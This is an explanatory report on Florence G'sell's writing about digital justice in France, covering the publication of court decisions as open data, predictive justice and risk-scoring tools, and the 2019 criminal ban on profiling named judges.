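# Florence G'sell on AI in the courts, predictive justice and "Justice numérique"

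## Florence G'sell and the digitisation of French courts

Digital justice (*justice numérique*) means moving court procedure online and using algorithms to help decide cases. Moving procedure online is largely an administrative matter. Litigants file claims through a website, lawyers exchange documents electronically, and parties attend hearings by video. Algorithms raise harder questions, because a program that predicts the outcome of a case may influence the judge deciding it. Florence G'sell, a French professor of private law, has written about both since 2017. During that period, France began to publish its court decisions in bulk, and private companies began to sell forecasts based on them.

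G'sell studied at Sciences Po in Paris and holds a doctorate in private law from the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. She also holds the *agrégation*, the competitive examination France uses to recruit many of its law professors, and is a member of the Paris Bar. Her early work dealt mainly with tort law, judicial systems and comparative law, according to an older Stanford University profile, *Florence G'Sell*. She is a professor at the University of Lorraine, currently on leave, and held a chair in digital governance and sovereignty at Sciences Po from 2019 to 2025. She is now a visiting professor at Stanford, where she directs the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, according to Stanford University's *Florence G'sell*. Her interests have shifted somewhat, and in Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), an interview about AI regulation, she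 discussed liability and insurance but not judges' use of algorithms. Her main texts on the courts date from 2017 to 2022, before most lawyers had tried a chatbot.

### Overburdened courts and the first legaltech companies

In November 2017 the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, released a report on the digital transition of the justice system. G'sell had contributed to the work, and she answered three questions about the report in the institute's *Justice: Get Digital* (2017). She started from "a deep crisis of justice as an institution", in which French courts were overloaded, short of equipment and staff, and poorly organised. At the time, individuals could not start a case online. A startup let them draft a claim on its platform, and the claim then went to the competent court by post.

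Lawyers use the term "legaltech" for such businesses, which sell software-based legal services, including outcome prediction. Others that G'sell mentioned ran mediation or arbitration online, or brought together people who had suffered similar damage. She expected startups to supply, sooner or later, every service that the state and the legal professions did not, as long as a viable business model existed. This is also an argument for public investment, because only the state is left to serve the types of litigant from whom no company can make money.

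Some of these companies sold predictive justice (*justice prédictive*), software that estimates the likely outcome of a case from a database of past judgments. By the following year, French startups were offering forecasts of maintenance payments and of compensation for breaking off an established business relationship, as G'sell (2018) reported in *L'automatisation des décisions de justice, jusqu'où ?*. Practising lawyers were buying these forecasts.

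The shortage of money is less severe than it was. Vignal (2026), in *Justice : pour la loi intégrale, « il faudra des moyens très importants »*, reported that the justice ministry's budget is to rise by €420 million in 2027, to almost €11 billion, and that the minister, Gérald Darmanin, put the increase over ten years at 61%. But the budget also covers France's prisons, so the total is a poor guide to how much money has reached the courts, and an even poorer guide to how much they have spent on computers.

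### Open data of court decisions

Forecasting software needs past judgments, but in 2017 most French judgments were unavailable. The courts had traditionally released only the decisions they considered legally interesting. The Law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016 replaced this selection with a general rule that the public is to have free electronic access to court decisions. Under this policy, known by the English name "open data", anyone may reuse the published decisions, including for profit.

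According to Daniel Ludet's working group (2025), in its report to the justice minister, *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*, the change came in by parliamentary amendment, with no prior impact study. Bertrand Louvel, then first president of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, had already told the magazine *Le Point* in April 2016 that he hoped to see every French judgment online one day. He said lawyers and judges would see trends in the case law, and citizens would have more confidence in the courts if they could better foresee their decisions.

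In a 2018 article, G'sell wrote that under 1% of first-instance and appeal decisions were on Légifrance, the government's legal website, citing a Senate record of April 2016. French courts produced more than four million decisions in 2016. Nearly 3.8 million of those came from the judicial courts, which hear civil and criminal cases. Separate administrative courts hear disputes with public bodies.

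The missing decisions mattered most for forecasting. The Cour de cassation checks whether lower courts have applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. Estimating how much maintenance a divorced parent is likely to pay requires thousands of judgments from the courts that set the amounts, and those courts had put almost nothing online.

Privacy concerns delayed the policy, because judgments name the people involved and may describe a divorce, an illness or a dismissal. Under the 2016 law, judgments could be published only after an analysis of the risk that readers could re-identify these people. In March 2019 Parliament dropped this condition and required the courts to mask the names of parties and third parties before release. Judges' names stayed in by default, but Parliament made it a crime to use them to profile the judges. A decree of June 2020 and a ministerial order of April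 2021 then set out the practical rules and a timetable.

The Cour de cassation is responsible for publishing the decisions of the judicial courts, which it does through the Judilibre database. It first pseudonymises the texts so that readers cannot link them to a particular person without additional information. An AI system does most of this work, and staff reread selected decisions, for instance when the content is sensitive or they doubt the software's output.

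The table shows the official starting dates listed in the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* and the number of decisions that Ludet's working group counted on Judilibre in July 2025.

| Court | Official date for civil, commercial and employment cases | Decisions on Judilibre, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cour de cassation | 30 September 2021 | about 550,000 (all types of case) |
| Courts of appeal | 30 April 2022 | about 500,000 |
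| Commercial courts | 31 December 2024 | more than 10,000 |
| *Tribunaux judiciaires* (general first-instance courts) | 30 September 2025 | about 225,000 |
| Labour courts | 30 September 2025 | still to come |

The total was close to 1.3 million decisions, far more than in 2018, but the highest court alone accounts for over two fifths of them and first-instance courts for less than a fifth. The working group expects the flow to reach nearly two million decisions a year once every court takes part. That would still be far below the 3.8 million that the judicial courts produced in 2016, probably in large part because the policy covers only decisions that courts deliver publicly.

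In mid-2025 Ludet's working group considered publication almost complete for civil cases and expected final criminal judgments, at first instance and on appeal, to follow by the end of 2026. Labour courts seem to have joined in the meantime. The legaltech site Pappers Justice had one labour-court ruling, *Conseil de Prud'hommes de Caen, Section activités diverses, 6 novembre 2026* (2026), online within weeks of the judgment, though a single ruling does not prove regular coverage. Légifrance still carried only a selection of lower-court decisions in July 2025, according to *Jurisprudence nationale*, the guide to national case law on the European Union's Portail e-Justice européen. Readers who want the fuller collection have to go to the Cour de cassation's site.

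Pappers lets visitors read decisions for free, adds AI-written summaries (with a warning that they may contain errors), and sells a subscription that includes more sources and an AI agent for lawyers. Businesses like this are one reason the minister asked Ludet's group whether the decisions should remain free for commercial users. Companies complained instead that competitors, including foreign ones, could piece together their finances and contracts from commercial judgments.

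The group proposed masking more information in the free public version, including company names, addresses and the names of judges, court clerks and lawyers. Legal publishers and legaltech companies could obtain fuller texts under agreements with the Cour de cassation that would set a fee and conditions for reuse. If Parliament adopted this proposal, a prediction startup might have to pay for details it can now download free. The companies best able to afford the fuller data would presumably gain an advantage over new ones.

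### What G'sell proposed in 2017

Most of this had not yet happened when G'sell spoke to the Institut Montaigne, and her proposals assumed that open data would arrive. She began with access to the courts, proposing that every litigant be able to start proceedings online, with a robot to help draft the claim, at least in cases where the law does not require a lawyer. Litigants would apply for legal aid through a platform linked to other public services. She also imagined a bot that would tell people which court to go to, which law applied and how likely their claim was to succeed.

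G'sell wanted the whole procedure to be paperless, and thought parties could, where possible, speak by videoconference or not appear at all. Courts could record hearings and make the recordings available to the parties and even to the public. Judges might deliver enforceable decisions orally, with a recording replacing the written text. Video would help people who live far from a court, and it might lead the state to rethink where it needs courts.

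To run all this, the working group behind the institute's report proposed a digital department in the Ministry of Justice to analyse data on the justice system and give those who work in it useful measures of activity. It also wanted a single high-level authority to take decisions and run experiments, and an independent advisory body to keep up a dialogue with lawyers and users of the courts. G'sell asked for a long-term investment plan, perhaps in a programming law (a statute that sets spending over several years), and a larger share of the ministry's IT budget for innovation.

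The group had also commissioned a survey of people who had divorced and heads of small and medium-sized companies who had been before the commercial courts. G'sell drew fourteen expectations from it, among them authority, cost, predictability and humanity. She gave no figures or ranking, so the survey leaves open questions such as whether a divorcing parent would accept a video link, or no hearing at all, in return for a quicker judgment.

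G'sell saw both benefits and risks in predictive justice. She thought the statistics could help judges and lawyers, and said that predictive tools "should be fully exploited" to give citizens better information. But she also feared that the statistics might sway judges for the worse, and that courts might "lose interest in the merits of each case". If a program reports that courts have rejected four out of five claims of a certain kind, that is useful to someone deciding whether to sue. But a judge has to determine whether the claim at hand belongs with the four or with the one, and an overworked judge has a strong incentive to rely on the statistic instead. Staff shortages make software attractive to the courts, but they also make this danger more serious.

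In 2017, G'sell wrote that someone would have to determine "reasonable and ethical standards" for the use of such tools, but she did not say what these should contain. French courts have since begun to write some standards of their own. The Cour de cassation's *IA : la Cour se dote d'une charte éthique* (2026) announced a charter in October 2026 that is meant to go beyond what regulation requires. But a charter that one court adopts for its own use of AI does not bind the companies that sell forecasts to litigants.

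### *Justice numérique* and *Le Big Data et le droit*

The legal publisher Dalloz released G'sell's *Justice numérique* on 29 September 2021. The 192-page paperback measures 8 by 12 centimetres, and its subtitle calls digital justice a challenge for the judicial world. Dalloz describes it as a survey of the digital transition of justice in its two main current forms, paperless procedure and the courts' adoption of AI through decision-support algorithms. The publisher's summary doesn't include G'sell's conclusions, so this report takes her arguments about algorithms from other texts, chiefly the 2018 article and "AI Judges", a chapter in a 2022 Cambridge University Press handbook.

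The two halves, paperless procedure and algorithms, match the two sides of the 2017 interview. Both need equipment, staff and money, but algorithms also need data. For algorithms that learn from past judgments, the data come from the open publication of those judgments.

A "decision support" tool recommends an outcome while a human judge keeps the power to decide, whereas a machine makes an automated decision with no human judgment on the individual case. A risk assessment tool, which scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, counts as decision support when a judge consults the score before ruling on release. Predictive justice software can also be decision support when a judge uses it, but not when a lawyer uses it to advise a client. Judge analytics are statistics on how a named judge decides, used to evaluate the judge, compare them with others or predict their decisions.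 They mostly interest people who have to appear before that judge.

A year before the small book, Dalloz published *Le Big Data et le droit* (2020), a volume edited by G'sell. It grew out of a March 2017 conference in Paris held by the University of Chicago's Coase-Sandor Institute, the University of Lorraine's Institut François Gény and the Institut des hautes études sur la justice. The volume has a wider range than the small book. According to the back cover, it deals with how lawyers in France and the United States should respond to tools that inform the release of defendants or forecast judgments, to legal duties tailored to the individual, and to machines that might one day reason about law and decide cases.

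## Algorithms that score defendants and forecast judgments

In the 2018 article on automating court decisions, G'sell discussed software that profiles people, for example by estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and software that predicts what a court will decide. She regarded the prediction software as a further step towards "algorithmic justice", although American judges were already consulting profiling software and the prediction software was still mainly a product for lawyers.

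A data scientist sees little difference between algorithms that score defendants and those that forecast judgments. In both, a program looks for patterns in a database of past cases and uses them to estimate the probability of an outcome, and the calculation is the same whether the outcome is a new arrest or an award of damages. G'sell argued that the two differ for a lawyer because a judgment, unlike a new offence, is an official decision that a judge in principle reaches by deliberating and applying a general rule to a particular case.

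The distinction matters most when a judge reads the forecast. A risk score estimates the defendant's future conduct, and the judge must still decide what the law requires in light of it. A forecast of the judgment already contains an answer to the legal question, and the judge makes the forecast correct by following it.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A risk assessment tool starts from recorded facts about a person, such as age, current charges and criminal history. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which New Jersey adopted in January 2017 when it gave up money bail, uses nine such facts. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the PSA's designers appear to have estimated the weight of each factor by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded the weights to whole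 numbers to make scoring easier. The points add up to a score, which leads to a recommendation that the judge is free to reject.

Someone has to decide which scores count as high risk. With a lower threshold, courts detain more people who would have done nothing wrong, but release fewer who go on to offend or fail to appear. Statistics can describe this trade-off but can't determine which threshold to choose.

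COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is harder to describe, because Equivant, the company that sells it, publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Most tools of this kind in use rely on older and simpler statistics, although G'sell presented them as part of the advance of big data and machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

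The secrecy around COMPAS led to *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. Loomis received a six-year sentence after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He argued that the proceedings were unfair because he could not effectively challenge the rating without knowing how the software produced it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016, though G'sell noted that other defendants were bringing similar challenges. The argument is weaker against a short table of points than against a product whose maker keeps the formula private.

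### The 25% fall in reoffending

G'sell thought that judges would find it hard to resist the recommendation of an algorithm whose effectiveness was difficult to dispute. Her main evidence was *Human decisions and machine predictions*, a 2017 working paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In the French text, she wrote that the paper had shown that algorithms of this type kept the most dangerous defendants in custody and cut reoffending before trial by 25%. Most readers would assume that the 25% was the measured effect of a tool in use.

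It was the result of a simulation. The published translation, G'sell's *Automating court decisions*, is closer to the original here. It quotes the paper's claim that such algorithms "can reduce crime" by up to 24.8% without more jailing, or reduce the jail population by 42% without more crime. These are alternatives, and both are upper estimates.

Kleinberg's team trained its own model, considerably more complex than the PSA or COMPAS, and calculated what would have happened if it had chosen which defendants to release. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if free, so the team made use of the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Defendants released by a lenient judge could stand in for similar ones jailed by a strict judge. For those whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, the team had to try different assumptions about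 what they would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that "crime" in these figures mainly meant failure to appear in court, so "reoffending" is a misleading word for most of it.

The simulation still shows that human judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%, which suggests that a good statistical tool could help them.

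G'sell also cited a contrary 2018 study, in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. G'sell summarised the study correctly, but the experiment probably overstated how well people predict. Participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right, which gave them a chance to improve that judges don't get. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse.

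Simple accuracy is a poor measure. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested reoffend, a program that never predicts an offence will be right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A systematic review from 2021 found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. This means the tools give the higher score to the person who doesn't reoffend in roughly three out of ten such pairs.

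The best evidence from courtrooms is the first randomised field trial of the PSA, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes in either direction as judges who did not see them. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. G'sell's expectation that judges would conform to such tools has little support so far, although the evidence is almost entirely American and concerns a handful of fairly simple tools.

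### Three forecasting tests

G'sell called the results of forecasting court decisions "spectacular" and cited three tests, all published in 2016 or 2017.

Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues built a model to determine whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right in 79% of cases. The dataset contained only 584 cases, split evenly between violations and non-violations, according to *The Judge Variable* (2025), so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Researchers who applied similar methods to larger datasets got lower scores.

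G'sell warned against reading too much into the 79%, because the model only had to choose between two answers on the basis of keywords in the application. But the model does not seem to have worked from applications. *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (Licoppe and Dumoulin, 2019) describes a model that inferred the outcome from the reasons given in the court's own judgments. A court writes its reasons to justify a result, and it selects and words the facts accordingly. Recovering the result from such a text is classification, and it is of little use to a litigant because the text, unlike an application, does not exist until the case is over.

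Daniel Katz and colleagues claimed to have correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2% of US Supreme Court cases. G'sell called this a comparable study and reported only the score. The Supreme Court overturns the lower court in most of the cases it hears, so a program that always predicted a reversal would also be right more than half the time.

In the third test, held in October 2017, a program called CaseCruncher Alpha competed with about a hundred London lawyers to predict the outcome of nearly 800 disputes over the fraudulent sale of insurance policies. The program was right 86.6% of the time and the lawyers 66.3%. G'sell relied on a BBC news report and repeated the caveat from the program's makers that it was superior only when the questions were precisely worded. The contest also covered only one type of dispute, probably a repetitive one.

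These scores are now dated, but the doubt about what the models had read remains. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had extracted from the published judgment with instructions to leave out the result. The models then predicted a win, a loss or some other outcome. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best model reached 0.62, while two legal experts with the same information reached about 0.51.

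The researchers then searched the model's vocabulary for phrases that might give the result away, such as "claimant failed to", and found 200, or 4% of the total. A model given only these phrases still scored 0.56, higher than the experts. But when the researchers retrained the original model without them, its score fell only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that published judgments contain a useful signal even without the obvious clues.

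This is encouraging for companies that have only published judgments to work with, but the list of phrases, which software drew up, was rough. A law professor agreed with the software on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary wage claim. Deleting phrases also doesn't undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention. Performance dropped when other researchers used Strasbourg documents written before the judgments, although information missing from those documents may explain part of the drop.

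Watson and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3.1, a general-purpose language model chosen partly for its low cost. It scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. Stronger models may well do better, but testing them on published cases is difficult because their training data may include the judgments. A convincing test would give lawyers and software the same file before the hearing and compare their forecasts with the eventual judgment.

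### Bargaining in the shadow of the algorithm

Forecasts can change how disputes end even if no judge sees them. G'sell drew on an old argument in the economics of law that lawsuits happen when the parties are unrealistic about what they can get from the judge. If open data gave lawyers reliable forecasts, they and their clients would tend to negotiate around the most probable result. Legal scholars speak of bargaining "in the shadow of the law". G'sell wrote that parties would now bargain in the shadow of the algorithm, and that this shift makes one shudder.

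In an invented example, a claimant sues for €20,000, and a trial would cost each side €2,000, whoever wins. The claimant will accept any offer above the expected award minus €2,000, and the defendant will pay anything up to the expected award plus €2,000.

| Claimant's chance of winning, according to the claimant | According to the defendant | Least the claimant accepts | Most the defendant pays |
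|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | €16,000 | €10,000 |
| 70% | 70% | €12,000 | €16,000 |
| 50% | 50% | €8,000 | €12,000 |

In the first row, the parties can't settle because the claimant demands €6,000 more than the defendant will offer. If both forecast 70%, they can settle for any amount from €12,000 to €16,000. A trial would cost the two sides €4,000 between them, a fifth of the sum at stake, so they can settle as long as the claimant's forecast is no more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's.

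The forecast also has this effect when it is wrong. If the claimant's true chance of winning is 50%, as in the last row, but both sides trust a program that puts it at 70%, the defendant will pay at least €12,000 to settle a claim worth €10,000 on average. Because the case settles, no judgment will reveal the error or correct the database.

In *The harmonization of justice will not take place*, Eloi-Hammer surveyed 17 makers and users of one such tool and reported that French lawyers do use forecasts in this way, particularly in mediation. But they don't take the results at face value, so the tool does not automatically produce uniform settlements. A shared forecast may also help the weaker party. One judge told Licoppe and Dumoulin that insurers' offers to victims tended to be lower than court awards in similar cases. A victim who could look up those awards would know when to refuse an offer.

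### G'sell's objections and French practice

G'sell's first objection was that algorithms can reproduce or amplify discrimination already present in their data. American risk tools do not use race, but they do use age, and Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. In a review of 11 studies, pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found them less reliable for defendants of colour. Most of this research tests whether people with the same prediction reoffend equally often in each group. Another test is whether the tool makes the same kinds of error equally often in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot in general pass both tests, so someone has to choose between them.

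The more immediate problem with French civil forecasts may be their crude categories. Eloi-Hammer found that these were sometimes too simple to account for individual circumstances. Judges who have tried the tools make a similar complaint.

In 2017 some judges at two courts of appeal tested a program for about three months in civil cases. Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed four of them at one court, and all four had lost interest because the program returned too many irrelevant judgments and did not let them search by the criteria they wanted. In a later experiment, reported in *Droit et intelligence artificielle* (2025), Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues gave family judges in a large city access to JurisData Analytics, a database of about 10,000 decisions with statistics on the sums awarded. The judges were to use it for the payments that compensate one spouse for a fall in living standards after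 divorce. Two never found the time to use it, and the most active judge used it for about ten cases.

These judges said they didn't need a machine for simple cases, although G'sell had expected the temptation to be greatest in simple, repetitive litigation. They used it to confirm a decision they had more or less made, or when a case was so unusual that their experience was no guide. But unusual cases have the fewest matches, and each criterion a judge added left fewer judgments to compare. Judges also couldn't award more than a party had claimed, so if the lawyer had asked for €50,000, they couldn't follow similar judgments that awarded €150,000.

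G'sell also doubted whether algorithms were compatible with the right to a fair trial. Loomis made this argument as a defendant, but a judge can face a similar problem. One of the family judges said that without an explanation of how a program had weighed the criteria, a judge would only be a machine applying a number from who knows where.

The objection most specific to French law concerns precedent. French judges decide under general rules in codes and statutes, and earlier judgments do not formally bind them. G'sell feared that a habit of predicting the future from the past would gradually turn this into a system based purely on precedents, and she asked what would then become of the general rules that guarantee equality before the law. Such a system would also differ from common-law precedent, because a common-law judge follows an earlier decision for the rank of the court and the reasons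 it gave, while a statistical average can give a badly reasoned judgment the same weight as a good one. G'sell seems to have meant something like this when she wrote of data "without any hierarchy".

However, general rules do not guarantee much equality in these divorce cases. The Civil Code lists criteria for the payment, such as the length of the marriage and the spouses' health, but does not say how much each should count. One judge told the researchers that the same file might lead to an award of €28,000 on a Monday and €15,000 on a Tuesday. A neighbouring court of appeal had made it known that it normally awarded nothing after marriages of less than ten years. The judges in the experiment thought five years was more reasonable, though no statute contains either figure.

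French judges also relied on past decisions well before legaltech companies offered to help. At the court of appeal that Licoppe and Dumoulin studied, judges had a spreadsheet of suggested compensation for unfair dismissal, based on the employee's age and length of service. For bodily injury there was a national reference document. The Cour de cassation overturns judgments that apply such scales without assessing the individual harm, but it makes an exception for the dismissal scale that the government introduced by ordinance in 2017. Hyde and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to forecasting tools. But a judgment can be challenged on this ground only if the judge expressly bases it on the tool, so an influence that the judge doesn't mention would be hard to contest.

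There are signs of such influence. One family judge already thought that a father who paid more than €3,000 a month for an 11-year-old was paying too much when she searched the database. The highest amount she found was €1,500, for a child with expensive hobbies. This made her more confident in her view, and she reduced the payment considerably. The same judge said that when she was short of time, she was tempted to look up what other judges had awarded before thinking the case through, which she called a trap.

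Past decisions probably influence judges more in injury cases, where judges already work within ranges and tend to follow the majority when in doubt. G'sell's worry about precedent is therefore more plausible there than in divorce cases. Both experiments involved only a few judges, and the tools they tested predate generative AI. LexisNexis, which makes JurisData Analytics, plans to replace it with an AI product. If the new product finds comparable cases in seconds, judges will lose their main practical reason for not using such a tool, but they will still face the time pressure that made the shortcut tempting.

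## France's 2019 ban on profiling individual judges

The forecasting tools that French judges and lawyers have tried combine the decisions of many judges. Judge analytics instead uses the names that normally appear on judgments to group them by judge. It then calculates, for instance, how often a judge rejects a certain type of claim or how much the judge usually awards. American companies sell such profiles to lawyers. In France, anyone who compiles one from published judgments can be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

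### What Article 33 forbids

The ban comes from Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019. It is now codified in article L. 111-13 of the *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* for the civil and criminal courts and article L. 10 of the *Code de justice administrative* for the administrative courts. The text, as Ludet's working group reproduced it in 2025, prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and members of the court registry with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "real or supposed" professional practices.

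The article does not define "identity data". The term includes names, but it is unclear whether it also covers a court, a chamber and a date when only one judge sits there. Replacing each name with a number probably doesn't avoid the ban, since European data protection law still treats data as personal if someone can work out whom they concern.

The ban protects *magistrats*, a term that covers prosecutors as well as judges. Among registry staff, the first version protected only civil servants. The government's *Amendement n° 800* at the Assemblée nationale extended it to the clerks of the commercial courts, who hold a public office but are not civil servants. The ban less certainly protects the businesspeople who judge cases in those courts, or the employers' and employees' representatives who sit in the labour courts, because they are not career *magistrats*. It does not cover lawyers,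 although Green deputies proposed adding them in a 2025 amendment.

Under the words "purpose or effect", a company may break the rule with a product it designed for something else. French criminal law generally requires intent for an offence this serious, so a court would still have to decide how much the company needed to know. The four verbs Parliament chose cover more than the "profiling" that politicians usually speak of banning. Taken literally, "analyse" could cover much ordinary legal scholarship.

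Anyone who breaks the ban faces the penalties for unlawfully collecting personal data, which are up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Companies can also be liable, and the general rule for corporate fines raises their maximum fivefold, to €1.5 million. The data protection authority can impose its own sanctions.

The table applies the ban's wording to some typical uses of published judgments. The answers are interpretations, and a court might disagree with some of them.

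| Use | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the usual award in a type of dispute | Lawful | The program doesn't need judges' names |
| Comparing two courts | Generally lawful | The figures describe courts, though this is doubtful where a single judge hears all such cases |
| Ranking named judges | Unlawful | This compares their practices |
| Forecasting a case with the judge's name as an input | Unlawful | This predicts how the judge will decide |
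| Studying one judge's decisions for academic research | Apparently unlawful | This analyses the judge's practices, and the ban has no exception for research |
| Ranking lawyers by success rate | Outside the ban | Only judges and registry members are covered, though data protection law still applies |

Academic studies are the hardest case. A law professor who comments on a single judgment and names the judge is literally analysing that judge's practice. Parliament probably did not intend to make this punishable by imprisonment, but the law does not set the number of judgments at which commentary becomes profiling.

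The ban is part of an article on published decisions and concerns their "reuse", so it probably doesn't cover a lawyer's own notes on the judges she has appeared before. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how a named judge tends to rule, and the answer draws on published judgments, either the user or the company behind the chatbot might be responsible for the reuse. Parliament probably did not consider this situation in 2019.

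### From the Cadiet report to the Constitutional Council

Before the courts could publish their decisions in bulk, the government had to decide how to handle the names in them. The justice ministry gave the question to a mission led by Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, who reported in January 2018. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by a software developer who gave evidence to the mission and blogs as pommedeterresautee, says that judges disagreed on the answer. By the developer's account, the mission feared that scores for individual judges would lead to targeted campaigns and "forum shopping", where a litigant picks the court most likely to find in their favour. It also worried that the public would think the result depended on the judge rather than the law.

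The Cadiet report cited a real example, SupraLegem, a website that in 2016 published the rates at which named administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. The developer had told the mission that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis the developer was doing.

Cadiet recommended transparency, flexible public oversight and certification for predictive tools, as the justice ministry noted in an answer to the Assemblée nationale. Parliament chose a much harsher approach to judge analytics. In November 2018, the deputies Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) proposed in *Amendement n° CL721* that judges' names be published but their reuse forbidden. They pointed out that no European country removed judges' names from its decisions at the time. Their amendment lapsed, but another at the Assemblée nationale, from the governing party La République en Marche, combined the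 same two ideas and contained the ban in almost its final form. Its sponsors argued that transparency should not lead to the profiling or ranking of judges.

The compromise depends on a distinction between naming a judge in a judgment and supplying the name as data. The Council of Europe had drawn this distinction in slides from May 2018. The parties need to know who judged them, so the decision has to name the judge. But a downloadable file of a million decisions serves other purposes, and including judges' names in it may enable profiling without making any single trial more open.

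Members of Parliament challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they come into force. The Council upheld the ban in decision no. 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019. It reasoned that Parliament had wanted to prevent people from processing personal data to profile judges and clerks, since such profiles could lead to pressure on them or to forum shopping, and so disrupt the courts. It found that the ban did not create an unjustified distinction between litigants or upset the balance between the parties that a fair procedure requires.

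The Council referred to profiles built by data processing, which supports a narrow reading of "analyse". Under that reading, the professor's comment on one judgment would be safe, but a statistical study of a named judge would not. The Council did not say what researchers may do.

The prison sentence drew attention abroad, where *Slate* ran the headline "France Kicks Data Scientists Out of Its Courts". The Paris lawyer Grégoire Triet showed the headline to a conference of patent attorneys in Vienna in October 2019, in *Legal tech, in view of the French judicial "analytics ban"*. The headline was an exaggeration, because the law still allowed forecasts by type of dispute.

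France is unusual because it set out to publish nearly all court decisions with the judges' names, then made it a crime to use those names to profile individual judges. In the United States, judges' names are always public and no law limits what companies do with them, according to Ludet's working group. Spain publishes decisions in a format that makes bulk analysis difficult, and gives usable files only to certain publishers under contract. German courts generally leave judges' names in, but an estimated 99% of German decisions are never published.

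### The case for the ban and the case against

One argument for the ban is that profiles of French judges would often be wrong. In many cases, three judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment, with no dissenting opinions. A profile would attribute the result to all three, even if one voted against it. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM, 2025), a judges' union, objects that statistics on named judges also ignore that panels change from case to case.

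Judges who sit alone are easier to profile, but a profile based on few cases can be misleading. In an invented example, two judges would each reject 60% of a certain type of claim in the long run. If each has decided only 20 such cases, there is about a one in four chance that their rejection rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points. A website that ranked them could then present one as strict and the other as lenient. Real judges also receive different cases, so a judge who handles the most serious files may look harsh for that reason alone.

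These errors are a reason for caution, but they don't obviously justify a prison sentence. The kind of certification Cadiet recommended could require a minimum number of cases and forbid profiles of panel members. The argument about pressure is stronger because it applies even to accurate profiles. A judge who learns that she is listed on a website as the most lenient in the region may become stricter, although nothing about her cases has changed. The USM calls this kind of pressure "insidious".

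French judges are also career professionals. In American states that elect their judges, voters have an obvious interest in a candidate's record. French litigants do not choose their judges, and their remedy for a bad decision is to appeal. In *Profiling of judges*, Shefet (2020) connects the ban with a tradition that treats the judge as an institution. In that tradition, anyone who profiles a judge to find personal preferences misunderstands what a judgment is.

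But judges have preferences whether or not the law recognises them, and experienced lawyers learn them. A large firm can collect the impressions of dozens of colleagues who have appeared before the same judge. Someone who goes to court only once, perhaps without a lawyer, has no such knowledge, and the ban stops a company or charity from supplying it from public data. The Constitutional Council found no unjustified distinction between litigants. The ban does formally treat them alike, but it probably protects an advantage that the better-connected side already had.

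The ban may do more harm to research. Kleinberg's American bail study depended on telling lenient judges from strict ones. A French researcher who grouped published judgments by judge to do the same would seem to be both analysing and comparing the judges' practices, even if the finished article named no one. The French family judge who admitted that the award in a divorce might depend on the day of the week described a problem that citizens have good reason to want measured. Outsiders can still measure differences between courts, but they cannot safely use the published names to find out how much of the variation comes from the individual judge.

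The ban also only partly prevents forum shopping. A French claimant normally has to sue where the defendant lives, but in contract disputes can often sue at the place of delivery or performance instead. A company can therefore look up which of two courts awards more and sue there, without using any judge's name. The ban does more to protect individual judges than to stop litigants choosing between courts. A research exception, with a duty not to publish results for identifiable judges, would preserve most of that protection while hindering research less.

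G'sell's 2017 interview and 2018 article predate the ban, so they do not give her view of it. Better places to look are "AI Judges" and her 2020 article in the journal *ERA Forum*, on the slow progress of predictive justice in France. Her earlier wish for better-informed citizens is a reason to oppose the ban, but her fear that statistics would sway judges is a reason to support it, since a public ranking might sway them more directly than an anonymous average.

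### The failed attempt to remove judges' names

By 2025, UNSA-SJ and the USM, unions representing court staff and judges, no longer thought the 2019 compromise was enough. In a letter of 19 June to the justice minister, they asked for names to be removed from all published decisions, citing generative AI among their reasons (UNSA-SJ and USM, 2025). The USM pointed out that Luxembourg already removed judges' names.

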